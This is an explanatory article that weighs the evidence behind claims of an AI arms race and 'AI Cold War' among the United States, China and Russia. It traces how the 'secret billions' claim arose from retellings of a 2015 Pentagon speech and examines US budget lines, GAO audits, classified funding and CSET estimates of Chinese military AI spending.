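# The feared AI arms race among Russia, the United States and China, and the "AI Cold War" debate

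## What is feared and who has claimed it

Since the mid-2010s, military officials, disarmament campaigners and journalists have warned that the United States, China and Russia are competing to build weapons that rely on artificial intelligence (AI). Many call this competition an arms race, and some go further and call it an "AI Cold War", after the 1947–1991 contest between the American and Soviet blocs. There are also claims that the three governments have put billions into such weapons out of public view.

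Armed forces have practical reasons to want AI. Missiles arrive faster than a crew can react, jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and drones and satellites collect more footage than analysts can watch. The fear is that if rivals rush to adopt AI, automated systems might escalate a clash before anyone can stop them, and commanders might field inadequately tested equipment.

### Weapons, autonomy and arms races

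In public debate, "AI weapon" is commonly used in a broad sense for any weapon or targeting system that relies on machine learning (software that derives its rules from examples) or comparable software for part of the sensing, selecting or deciding. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. The two categories only partly overlap. Project Maven, the US Defense Department's software for sifting intelligence and ranking possible targets, is an AI weapon in the broad sense, but it is not autonomous, because officers decide what to strike. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon officials, would not call such software a weapon at all, as they explain in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a shipborne defence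 that detects and fires at incoming threats faster than any human could, is autonomous but dates from the 1980s, long before the present boom in AI.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that autonomy is a matter of degree, as drones show. A remote pilot flies the American Reaper, which Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* treats as typical of older unmanned weapons. Some small attack drones are more autonomous. Their pilot marks a vehicle on a screen, and software then steers the drone into it, even if jamming breaks the link. In the Vietnam War, people similarly identified the bridges that American aircraft attacked with guided bombs, and the bombs steered themselves. The usual example of a drone that chooses its own target is the Turkish Kargu, a four-rotor craft that Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* counts among weapons able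 to find, select and attack targets without human supervision.

According to Stanford CIS's *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, said the dividing question is whether a human has designated the target or the system is deciding what counts as one.

Whether there is a race, and when it began, depends on where a writer draws that line. Human Rights Watch (2018) held that fully autonomous weapons, meaning those without "meaningful human control", did not yet exist. Human Rights Watch (2020) described armed drones with remote pilots as "precursors" of such weapons. On a strict definition, there was nothing to race over in 2018 except research. If precursors count, the race is decades old and includes spending on nearly every military drone. Governments have not agreed on a definition either. Negotiators in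 Geneva began working on one for lethal autonomous weapons about ten years ago, but according to Horowitz and Kahn they have only recently agreed even on how to characterise them.

An arms race is a rapid build-up of weapons by rival states, each responding to the other. A state that buys drones because they are cheap, or because its own industry has learned to make them, is building up but not racing, because it isn't responding to a rival. Horowitz has objected to arms-race language for AI on roughly these grounds. He says AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and nobody talks about an electricity arms race.

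In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to feel safer make its rival less safe and prompt the rival to arm. A race can then start between states that would each prefer to avoid one. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied the idea to AI in Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons race*, warning that officials who treat AI as an arms race may bring one about. A race can also start without a security dilemma, when a state arms because it means to attack. Reassuring such a state would do little good.

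### How the fear grew, 2014 to 2026

The subject was on the front pages by November 2014. *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014), a New York Times report, described a test off southern California the year before. An American B-1 bomber launched an experimental missile, which broke contact with its operators halfway to its destination, picked one of three ships and hit it. Steve Omohundro, a physicist and AI specialist, said in the report, which the Deccan Herald also ran, that "an autonomous weapons arms race is already taking place". Markoff wrote that Britain, Israel and Norway were already deploying missiles and drones of this general type.

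In 2015 more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against what Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, quotes as an impending "military AI arms race". IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* names the academics Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Toby Walsh as the letter's organisers. They worried as much about cheap weapons as about great powers, and imagined small armed robots on the black market that one person could use to kill thousands. In August 2017 the signatories of a second letter warned of armed conflict on a larger scale than ever and at speeds beyond human comprehension, according to Common Dreams' *Demanding Ban on Killer Robots, Tech Experts Warn* (2017).

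By then attention had shifted to the three largest military powers. During 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and President Vladimir Putin told Russian students that the leader in AI would rule the world. Comparisons with the Cold War soon followed. In January 2018, Straub's *Artificial intelligence is the weapon of the next Cold War* described a contest between the United States and Russia, based on Putin's apparent hope that AI might offset an American defence budget nearly ten times Russia's. In October 2018 Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer published "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All" in Wired, with China in Russia's place. The phrase is still associated with the United States and China. Vision of Humanity now dates the rivalry from China's 2017 plan and describes it as a technological competition, of which weapons are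 only a part.

Campaigners focused on the narrower military question. In 2019 the Dutch peace organisation PAX saw "clear signs" that an AI arms race was starting. Quartz listed the seven countries PAX meant: the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and South Korea.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shifted the argument from prototypes to weapons used in combat. *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*, by Sheera Frenkel, Paul Mozur and Adam Satariano (The New York Times, April 2026), reports that Ukrainian forces turned hobby racing drones into weapons, some of which gained autonomous functions, and that Russia added autonomous targeting to its Lancet attack drone. It also describes American officers using Maven, with a military version of the Claude chatbot built in, to help generate thousands of targets in the opening weeks of the 2026 campaign against Iran.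 *How the US is merging artificial intelligence and warfare* (DW, May 2026) reported Pentagon contracts to bring commercial AI into classified networks. By October, according to Horowitz and Kahn, the US Senate's draft defence bill contained dozens of pages on autonomous weapons and military AI.

### Where the "secret billions" come from

The claim about hidden money is that Russia, the United States and China are secretly spending billions of dollars on AI weapons. No one can be traced as the first to make the full claim. The writers who come closest to it cite no leaked budget, audit or other document that would establish it. Its parts seem to have come together over about a year, mostly through retelling.

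As early as 2014, Markoff wrote that the details of more advanced autonomous weapons "usually are kept secret", but the passage, which Innovation Toronto reproduces, mentions no sum of money. The earliest traceable statement that mentions billions of dollars, AI weapons and secrecy together is a speech that Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, gave on 14 December 2015, and it concerns only American money.

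Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, set out the "third offset strategy", the Pentagon's plan to keep a technological lead over China and Russia. The earlier offsets were battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s and precision-guided munitions from the 1970s. He told his audience to expect about $12 billion to $15 billion for the strategy in the 2017 budget, not $30 billion, to fund "wargaming, experimentation and demonstrations". This work would test whether five ideas were sound: learning machines for warning and fast defence, software to help commanders decide, wearable aids for soldiers, joint operations by people and unmanned vehicles, and networked semi-autonomous weapons that could withstand jamming and cyberattack. Only the last is a weapon in the ordinary sense, although most of the five involve AI.

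Near the end of the speech, Work said the United States would "reveal to deter and conceal for warfighting advantage", and that he wanted competitors to wonder what lay "behind the black curtain". He spoke only briefly about the rivals, saying that China was investing heavily in robotics and autonomy and that Russia's chief of general staff had talked of fully robotic units. He gave no figure for either country's spending and did not call it secret.

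All the elements of the later claim came up that morning, but they were combined differently. Work announced the American sum in public. He proposed to hide only the performance of particular weapons, and he meant to reveal some of those weapons because a weapon can't deter adversaries who don't know about it.

Some retellings described the money as funding for AI weapons. Shalal reported its purposes correctly for Reuters the same day, in *Pentagon eyes $12-15 billion for early work on new technologies*, but went on in the next sentence to autonomous weapons and deep-learning machines, and a hurried reader could easily connect the two. Business Insider ran Reuters' opening sentence under a headline about at least $12 billion for AI weapon technology. A day later Conn (2015), in *Pentagon Seeks $12 -$15 Billion for AI Weapons Research*, wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned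 with risks from AI, that the whole sum was for "the development of AI weapons" and that the research would be "strictly classified". She cited Reuters and quoted the black curtain remark. Work did not say in his speech that the research as a whole would be classified.

Trade reporters who covered the same speech did not make this leap. Defense Daily headlined its report *DoD Pledges Roughly $13 Billion For Third Offset Strategy Wargaming, Experimentation*. Breaking Defense's *Will US Pursue ‘Enhanced Human Ops?’ DepSecDef Wonders* (2015) added that substantial funding would come only in later years, for proven technologies. The strategy did centre on AI, and Conn's reading was more loose than invented. But she described money for testing ideas as money for weapons, and took a remark about concealing capabilities to mean a secret programme.

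The three-power version of the fear appeared nearly complete in October 2016, when Rosenberg and Markoff (2016) reported in *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* that "almost unnoticed outside defense circles" the Pentagon was spending billions on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and that China and Russia were "also pouring money into similar research". They cited the Pentagon's latest published budget, which allotted $18 billion over three years to technologies that included those needed for autonomous weapons, with $3 billion of it specifically for combat teams of humans and machines. For China and Russia they relied on defence officials and gave no amounts.

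Campaigners repeated the claim about spending but not the one about secrecy. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2018 that six countries, including Russia, the United States and China, had "invested heavily" in autonomous weapons, and it used nearly the same words in its survey of the positions of 97 states. Neither passage gives a figure. When writers did give one, it sometimes did not match the claim it was meant to support. The Independent's 2018 report *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting* supported its forecast of widespread killer robots with figures for global spending on all robotics, and gave the 2016 figure in pounds and the 2020 figure in dollars.

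The word "secret" is also used for things that are not secret. Red Hot Cyber's *The secret AI race* (2025) uses it in a headline about the United States, China and billions of dollars, but the article describes investments planned by the United States, China and the European Union, and Russia is not among them. The article is a weak source for anything except how loosely people use the phrase.

The Times report of April 2026 is the most careful statement of the idea, and it claims less than the slogan. Frenkel, Mozur and Satariano write that nations have "quietly" tried to outdo one another, that many programmes are still in research and development, and that "budgets are classified". They also report that the Pentagon openly requested more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in its latest budget, and that its longer-run spending is hard to total because the money is spread across many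 programmes. For China, they cite unnamed researchers who think its spending is comparable to America's. For Russia, they cite analysts who say it has invested but give no figure. The Indian Express carried the syndicated version under a more alarming title, *Mutually automated destruction* (2026). The three reporters never write that each power has secretly spent billions. A reader could draw that claim from the report only by conflating different kinds of obscurity, such as classified budgets and spending spread across many programmes.

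### Four claims that need different evidence

Talk of an AI arms race usually combines four claims, any one of which could be true without the others: that the spending is large and hidden, that the three countries are reacting to one another, that their rivalry amounts to a cold war, and that competition leads armed forces to deploy AI sooner and test it less.

AI spending can be hidden in at least three ways. A government may classify the purpose or cost of a programme. It may publish the figures but scatter them across hundreds of budget lines, few of which are labelled AI. In a closed political system, it may never disclose a breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell a secret programme from an unreported one. The United States combines the first two, which is why the Times could accurately call budgets classified and also quote a public request for $13 billion.

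Scattered spending and secret spending require different kinds of evidence. Anyone with enough time and a definition of "AI weapon" can add up scattered spending, and most disagreements about the total will come from the definition. Evidence of strictly secret spending has to come from an official admission, a leak, a declassified file, or inference from a classified total. Estimates for a closed government have to rely on tenders, company records and visible hardware, and they have wide margins of error. A gap in the public record is consistent with a large hidden programme, a small one, or none. Anyone who claims that a secret sum runs to billions should be able to explain how the figure became known.

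Two countries can increase spending at the same time without reacting to each other, because the same technology became available to both. Work himself stressed that commercial firms were driving AI and that everyone would be able to use their advances. Showing that one country reacted to another requires evidence that a particular act by one led to a decision by the other, and some reason to think the decision would have been different without that act.

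The Times reporters describe a possible case of one country reacting to another. In September 2025 China paraded drones designed to fly alongside fighter jets. According to unnamed American officials, the Pentagon concluded that its own programme was behind and pressed companies to speed up. In March 2026 the firm Anduril began making a similar aircraft at its Ohio factory, three months ahead of schedule. This is decent evidence of a modest reaction. Production was already scheduled, so the parade could have hastened it but could not have caused the project. The reporters also cite Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement documents and found systems that mirror American ones. Such copying comes closer to meeting the definition of an arms race than matching budget increases do.

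Even proof of an arms race would not settle whether there is an AI cold war. The Cold War was a lasting contest between two blocs, so the relevant evidence would be about alliances, divided trade and technology, pressure on third countries to choose a side, and how long the hostility persists. Weapons spending is little evidence of most of these. Writers also differ on who the opponent is, since Straub had Russia in mind and most later writers mean China. Frenkel, Mozur and Satariano report that experts see a resemblance to the Cold War but caution that start-ups and investors now matter as much as governments, and that countries such as Turkey and Pakistan can develop AI arms too. An EBSCO encyclopedia entry is more sceptical, concluding that despite the speculation about an AI cold war, nobody can prove a military AI race is under way. That seems too strong if it means nobody can prove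 any reaction to a rival at all, but about right if it means nobody can prove a general build-up driven by the rivalry itself.

One fear is that an arms race would lead to **less testing**. Armed forces use test and evaluation to establish, before fielding a system, that it works and that any failure is safe. Scharre argued in 2019 that security bureaucracies have strong incentives to stay ahead of others, and that chasing speed can push aside safety research. His argument is a reason to expect a problem, but showing that one exists would require evidence of waived or shortened trials, cuts to testing staff, or systems in service despite known faults. It would also require some sign that fear of a rival was the cause, because tight budgets and impatient ministers can have the same effects.

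Jack Shanahan, the retired general who helped create Project Maven, links this last worry to spending. He told the Times that armed forces risk fielding "untested, unsafe and unproven systems" because each side suspects the other of hiding something. He did not say that this had already happened. If he is right, believing that a rival is secretly spending billions could lead a military to shorten its testing, whether or not the belief is true.

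## American budgets: what is published and what is classified

The published US defence budget lists the cost of thousands of separate programmes but does not show how much of the money goes to AI.

### How a request is built

Each year the president asks Congress for money for the fiscal year beginning on 1 October, and Congress can grant more than requested, less, or nothing. A defence spending bill mainly covers military pay, operations and maintenance, the procurement of equipment, and research and testing, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Other bills fund nuclear warheads and military construction.

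An AI system may draw on several of these accounts, so anyone who adds up only one can miss part of the cost. For a drone that recognises vehicles, the Army would use research money to write and test the software and procurement money to buy the finished drones. Once units have the drones, operations money would pay for repairs and computing time. The boundaries between accounts are also loose. In April 2026 Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told reporters that the Pentagon can buy items with research money, though it doesn't usually buy a large lot of any one item that way (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, 2026).

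In December 2020 Congress told the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, to list every AI project with its budget line and funding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the result in two reports in early 2022. The first, *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), dealt with weapon systems and broke down the 685 projects the centre had found. The Army had 232, the Navy 215, the Air Force and Space Force together 80, the Marine Corps 33 and other Pentagon bodies 125. Research accounts paid for 602 of the projects and procurement accounts for 83, which fits GAO's finding that most AI for combat was still in development.

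The centre could not put a total cost on the list because the budget papers did not show how much of each project's cost was for AI. The papers often did not describe the AI at all. If a new aircraft carried image-recognition software, for example, its budget line would give only the cost of the whole aircraft. Officials therefore could not work out how much the department spent on AI, or how much of that was for fighting rather than logistics or office work.

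GAO's second report, published in March 2022, identified larger gaps. The centre had left out all classified projects and everything funded through operations and maintenance, including its own operating budget. It said nobody had fully converted the budget papers for that work into searchable form. Officials could not estimate how many projects were missing. GAO also surveyed 39 Pentagon organisations and found that they had no consistent definition of AI. A separate rule on reporting information technology exempts most software embedded in weapon systems, including much of what people mean by an AI weapon, because such software is hard to identify in the budget.

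GAO recommended a plan for completing the inventory, and the Pentagon agreed. The audits are strong evidence that the Pentagon itself had no AI total in 2021, but they cannot show how far it has since filled the gaps. Outsiders cannot repeat the count because GAO removed the centre's working definitions of AI, which the Pentagon considered sensitive, from the public version.

### Counting AI, autonomy and drones

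There is no official total for AI spending, so each published figure depends on whether its author counted "unmanned", "autonomous" or "AI" programs. Unmanned aircraft include some that a remote pilot flies throughout, and autonomous ones may rely on conventional software that has learned nothing from data. AI also includes programs that involve no vehicle, such as those that sort intelligence reports or predict when an engine will fail.

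Older figures for Pentagon AI spending are hard to compare because they measure different things. Govini, an American data company, counted $5.6 billion in 2011 and $7.4 billion in 2016, but its totals included big data and cloud computing. For fiscal 2022 the Pentagon requested $874 million for AI, up from $841 million the year before, and GAO warned that neither sum covered all the Pentagon's AI investments. Neither Govini's 2016 figure nor the 2022 request is a count of AI weapons, and comparing the two would wrongly suggest that American spending on military AI had fallen by almost 90%.

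### The $13.4 billion request for 2026

The request of more than $13 billion that the Times reported was for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. Breaking Defense (2025) and DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* published a breakdown from a senior defence official whom neither outlet named. The shares below are calculated from that breakdown.

| What the money was for | Amount | Share of $13.4 billion |
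|---|---|---|
| Unmanned and remotely operated aircraft | $9.4 billion | 70% |
| Vessels on the water | $1.7 billion | 13% |
| Autonomy software and other shared technology | $1.2 billion | 9% |
| Underwater systems | $734 million | 5% |
| Ground vehicles | $210 million | 2% |

These amounts add up to only about $13.2 billion. CDO Magazine (2025) lists a further $200 million for "AI and automation technologies", which would bring the sum to $13.4 billion after rounding. This item probably accounts for the difference, although rounding in the other figures could also explain it.

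On the narrowest count, AI was $200 million of the request, or about 1.5 per cent. Adding the software and shared technology brings it to $1.4 billion, roughly a tenth. The broadest count is the whole $13.4 billion, but that includes remotely operated aircraft, a category that would cover drones like the Reaper. The true figure lies somewhere between the narrowest and broadest counts, because the first leaves out software whose cost is part of the price of a drone and the second treats engines, airframes and fuel tanks as AI. The published breakdown does not allow a closer estimate.

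Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the $13.4 billion scattered through the budget, at an average of less than $40 million a line. For Inside Defense, he searched the supporting documents for the words "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated", and 62 of the matches were in procurement papers. Some trade publications presented the money as something new. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, wrote that the Pentagon had given autonomy and AI a separate budget line for the first time, but there was no such single line.

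A search like this shows how widely the money is spread, but it is less useful for measuring spending on AI. It can include a program that is mostly about something else because the description mentions autonomy once, and it would miss a targeting program whose description mentions only "machine learning". The money is scattered across 348 lines, but all of them are public.

### The 2027 request and what Congress did with it

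In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion in fiscal 2027 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which had received $225.9 million the year before. Breaking Defense calculated the increase at 24,070 per cent. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes DAWG as a little-known office that works with US commandos to test various systems. DAWG had absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era project to acquire thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific.

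Much of that increase came from moving work under one heading. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the request brought "all unmanned efforts" under coordinated oversight for the first time, including procurement, operations, training and upkeep. DefenseScoop (2026) more fairly compared the $13.4 billion for 2026 with $53.6 billion for 2027, a fourfold increase. Even these figures are not fully comparable, because the 2027 sum also covered "contested logistics", or supplying troops under attack.

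The larger "autonomy" figure also left out some of the most weapon-like systems, though it included the upkeep of existing drones. Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, listed another $21 billion separately for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as collaborative combat aircraft, the type of drone that Anduril makes in Ohio to accompany fighters.

The administration also sought $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. This was the largest sum labelled as AI, but the infrastructure might equally serve weapons, intelligence analysis or administration. The 2027 request for military AI approaches $100 billion if all of this infrastructure is included, but it could be a small fraction of that if only AI in weapons is counted.

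Only $1 billion of DAWG's $54.6 billion was in the ordinary budget. The administration put the other $53.6 billion in a separate $350 billion package that it hoped to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority in the Senate approve certain spending. Hurst said it did so because reconciliation would give the Pentagon more freedom over when to commit the money and suited one-off increases, and because drone technology was changing quickly.

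In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27, along party lines, to approve a bill with $1 billion for DAWG, matching the ordinary budget request. The committee called the plan's reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*.

The Senate committee's chair, Susan Collins, released a more generous bill in November. It would provide $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including $3 billion in "additional" funding for DAWG, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. If the $3 billion is on top of the $1 billion in the ordinary request, DAWG would receive about $4 billion, or 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted. The committee would also spread the drone money across the armed services, which would again make it harder to track.

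The senators wanted more drones too, but objected to the funding method. In their explanatory statement, they argued that one-off money gives manufacturers no reason to build factories, and pointed out that the Pentagon had committed only half of an earlier reconciliation package almost a year after Congress passed it. Treating a request as spending can therefore mislead, because even when Congress agrees, a government can announce tens of billions and take years to place the orders.

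The November elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. By late November the House had passed only three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, largely at the previous year's levels. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* described the reconciliation plan as apparently at a dead end. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, expected total defence funding to be closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.5 trillion President Trump wanted, according to Defense Daily's *Coons*.

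In early December 2026 the $53.6 billion was still only a request from the administration. It is the best evidence that American ambitions for drones have grown sharply, but it is a poor guide to actual spending, and by itself it cannot show that Washington was reacting to a rival.

### How classified spending works

Secret work cannot be identified in any of these figures. The Pentagon conceals it in several ways, some of which reveal more than others.

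A special access programme is restricted to people specifically approved for it, and a top-secret clearance alone is not enough. The Pentagon acknowledges some of these programmes but hides their details, and it does not admit that others exist. It reports on them to the defence committees in Congress, but may tell only a few senior members about the most sensitive ones. Most members of Congress therefore vote on spending they cannot examine.

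Other secret work appears in the public budget with an amount but no explanation. Tables of research spending include lines labelled only "Classified Programs". The Navy has for years listed research under code names such as Chalk Eagle and Link Plumeria. A reader can see how much money the Navy wants for Link Plumeria, but not whether it involves AI, submarines or something else.

Even less is public about intelligence spending. The government publishes two yearly totals, one for the National Intelligence Program, which covers the CIA and other agencies, and one for the Military Intelligence Program, which supports the armed forces. For fiscal 2024 they were $76.5 billion and $29.8 billion, about $106 billion in total. The government does not publish how much of either total goes to each agency or technology. Much of this money passes through the defence budget, and the Senate committee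 describes its 2027 bill as funding both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Adding the intelligence totals to the Pentagon's classified lines would therefore count some of the same dollars twice.

Classified research has been growing. Defense One (2025) reported that classified programmes could receive an extra $7.5 billion in research money in fiscal 2026. The whole research request that year was $142 billion, which reconciliation money could raise to $179.1 billion (Cushman, *Pentagon Budget 2026*). The classified increase was more than half the published request for autonomous systems, but it does not measure AI spending, because the money could have paid for satellites, missiles or aircraft.

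### How much AI could be hidden

These totals are large enough to include billions of dollars of secret AI spending. One per cent of the intelligence budget would be about $1.1 billion, and 5 per cent would be about $5.3 billion. Ten per cent of the $7.5 billion increase in classified research would be $750 million, nearly four times the amount that the Pentagon openly labelled as AI and automation in 2026. These percentages are only illustrations, because no public evidence favours one over another.

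Much larger sums are harder to believe, though not impossible. Matching the $13.4 billion request from intelligence money alone would take about an eighth of the intelligence budget, which also pays for satellites, eavesdropping and tens of thousands of staff. Large numbers of drones also need factories, suppliers and trained crews, which are difficult to hide for long. Software is easier to keep secret, because a program that picks targets from satellite images could cost a great deal to develop without producing anything outsiders could photograph.

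Officials have effectively confirmed that some AI work is secret. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center told Congress that its inventory left out classified AI activities. GAO also lists the Navy's 2019 AI strategy, marked secret, among the documents it used.

The inventory listed only 80 projects for the Air Force and Space Force, against 232 for the Army, even though the Air Force has by far the largest research budget of the services. The Senate's 2027 bill would give it $67.4 billion for research, compared with $29.9 billion for the Navy and $19.4 billion for the Army. The number of projects alone does not show whether the Air Force does more of its AI work in classified programmes, which the inventory omitted, or just groups its work into fewer, larger budget lines.

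The claim that the United States secretly spends billions on AI is plausible but unproven. The government has openly asked for billions for drones and autonomy, mostly for vehicles whose AI content nobody has measured. It also funds some AI in secret, and could well be spending more than a billion dollars a year on it. But nobody outside the classified system can show that it does, or how much of the money goes to weapons rather than to analysing intelligence. Even people inside the system had no complete figure in 2021, since the list they gave Congress omitted classified work and they could not say how much the rest cost.

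## Estimates of Chinese and Russian spending

China and Russia publish far less about their military budgets than the United States does. Neither itemises its spending on military AI, so the available figures are outsiders' estimates and depend heavily on the method used.

### How outsiders arrive at a figure

One approach is to multiply a published total, such as a government's spending on science, by the share that probably goes to AI. This can capture spending that no public document describes. But analysts usually have to take the share from a better documented area of spending, and a small error in it can change the estimate by billions.

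Another approach is to add up the prices of the contracts that an armed force publishes. Each contract is solid evidence of a particular order, but the total leaves out whatever the force buys in secret or develops in its own laboratories.

In *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures* (2019), Colvin, Babou and colleagues pointed out that China's central and local governments had announced large sums for AI, but that it was unclear how much of the money they were actually spending, who was providing it or who was receiving it.

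### From 343 contracts to $1.6 billion

The best-known figure for China comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) estimated that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes China's navy and air force, probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment. The researchers started from contracts and calculated the figure as a share of a published total.

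The authors started with 66,207 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 21,086 were notices that a supplier had won an equipment contract, and most of the others were invitations to bid, enquiries and statements of requirements. The authors set aside the award notices marked confidential or secret, which contained little information, leaving 18,354 open awards for goods ranging from toilet seats and ball bearings to complete combat drones. The PLA's service branches issued only 3,726 of these, and state-owned companies, research institutes and regional commands issued the rest.

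To find the AI contracts, the researchers searched the names for 14 keywords, including "algorithm", "unmanned", "intelligent", "prediction" and "robot", which matched 523 contracts. They read the descriptions and removed 180 with no clear link to AI. The word "learning", for example, had matched contracts for military education as well as machine learning. The remaining 343 contracts were 1.9 per cent of the open awards.

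The authors deliberately defined AI broadly, counting off-the-shelf drones, intelligent weather monitoring and intelligent power distribution, but not drone wing parts or "intelligent welding systems". About a third of the 343 contracts (121) were for vehicles, mostly aircraft, and the authors acknowledged that they could not tell how intelligent most of these were, or whether they used machine learning. Another 63 were for intelligence and surveillance, and 38 for maintenance and logistics. One of the army's larger purchases was a $275,000 "intelligent packaging system" for bullets, which counts as military AI although few people would call it an AI weapon.

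Only 205 of the 343 notices gave a price. The cheapest contract was $1,300 for an alarm detector and the dearest $3 million for a system to manage drone data. The average was about $240,000, and together they came to $49 million. (A footnote gives the same total as 3.5 billion yuan, which is ten times too much.)

The authors then turned to China's official defence budget, which was $209 billion for 2021. In 2017, the last year with a detailed breakdown, 41 per cent of the budget went on equipment, and the same share of the 2021 budget would be about $86 billion. They assumed that AI's share of equipment spending matched its 1.9 per cent share of the open contracts, which gives $1.6 billion for AI.

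### Reworking the estimate

The weak point in the CSET calculation is that the 1.9 per cent is AI's share of the number of contracts rather than of spending. If an army signs 98 contracts for trucks at $1 million each and two for software at $100,000 each, AI accounts for 2 per cent of its contracts but only 0.2 per cent of its spending. The calculation holds only if the average AI contract costs as much as the average equipment contract, but the equipment budget also pays for warships, fighters and missiles.

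The estimate falls to $0.8 billion if AI contracts cost half the average, and rises to about $3.3 billion if they cost twice the average. Fedasiuk and colleagues called their result a floor, because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret and much AI spending goes to research. Those are good reasons to think the true figure could be higher, but the result is not strictly a floor, since an ordinary difference in price would push it below $1.6 billion.

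If the 138 AI contracts without a price cost the same on average as the others, all 343 would come to about $82 million over eight months, or roughly $120 million a year. The published extrapolation, $1.6 billion a year, is 13 times that. To spend $1.6 billion on contracts signed at the 2020 rate, the PLA would have to pay about $3.1 million for each one, more than the most expensive contract in the sample cost. So more than nine-tenths of the estimate consists of purchases that outsiders have not seen.

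Other assumptions matter too. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others as CSET had them.

| Assumption | Annual estimate |
|---|---|
| As published | $1.6 billion |
| AI contracts cost half as much as the average equipment contract | $0.8 billion |
| No vehicle contract counts as AI | $1.0 billion |
| China's total military spending is $252 billion, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated for 2020 | $2.0 billion |
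| AI's share is 5 per cent, as it was among contracts from the PLA's five service branches | $4.3 billion |

The results range from under $1 billion to more than $4 billion, and the published data do not strongly favour any one row. The paper's broader conclusion that annual spending was in the low billions is reasonable. The $1.6 billion figure is best read as one point in that range, although news reports and later papers often quote it as if it were a counted total.

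### Research money and the $70 billion claim

CSET had used a different method two years earlier. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) set out to estimate how much the Chinese government spent on AI research and development in 2018, partly because much larger figures were circulating.

They began with the finance ministry's figure for all government spending on science and technology, 832.7 billion yuan, or about $121 billion. For civilian research, they counted the projects that involved AI in two large programmes that published project descriptions. They put AI's share of basic research at 1 to 3 per cent. The share of applied research depended on how AI was defined. Of 594 projects in the funding calls they examined, 22 mentioned AI, intelligent systems or methods such as neural networks, while 85 qualified if robotics and "smart" systems were included. After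 allowing for the cost of hardware in the robotics projects, they estimated the applied share at 3 to 10 per cent. They applied these shares to all civilian research and got $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion.

Estimating military research spending required bolder assumptions. The ministry had attributed only part of its science spending to specific headings, leaving $44.8 billion unexplained. Earlier scholars had treated such a remainder as largely military. Acharya and Arnold thought it highly unlikely that all of it was military, but assumed so to find an upper limit. In line with a study of 2011 spending, they assumed that 60 per cent of it, about $27 billion, went to research and development. They had no evidence about AI's share of that, so they used a range of 1 to 10 per cent from the civilian programmes. The resulting estimate was $300 million to $2.7 billion, which they held with "very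 low certainty".

A range whose top is nine times its bottom is of little use for tracking Chinese spending from year to year, but it is much more useful for ruling out claims about that spending. In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, said that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not say that this was government money, or that it was for research or weapons, and nobody has published the method behind either number. Commentators nevertheless treated the $70 billion as state spending. An article in The Hill compared it with the Pentagon's $4 billion for AI research.

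The $70 billion figure is not credible as an estimate of government AI research. China's finance ministry itemised $63.3 billion of civilian research and development across all subjects in 2018. Even with the most generous allowance for military research, the total was about $90 billion, and AI would have had to account for more than three-quarters of it. Acharya and Arnold concluded that the government had probably spent a few billion dollars on civilian and military AI research combined, and at most something closer to $10 billion.

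The only known source for Jamieson's two figures is her speech. They may have come from a sound intelligence estimate of everything that Chinese companies, cities and ministries spend on AI, or from a market forecast. Nobody can use them as evidence about weapons without knowing how they were calculated.

### Military-civil fusion as a channel for money

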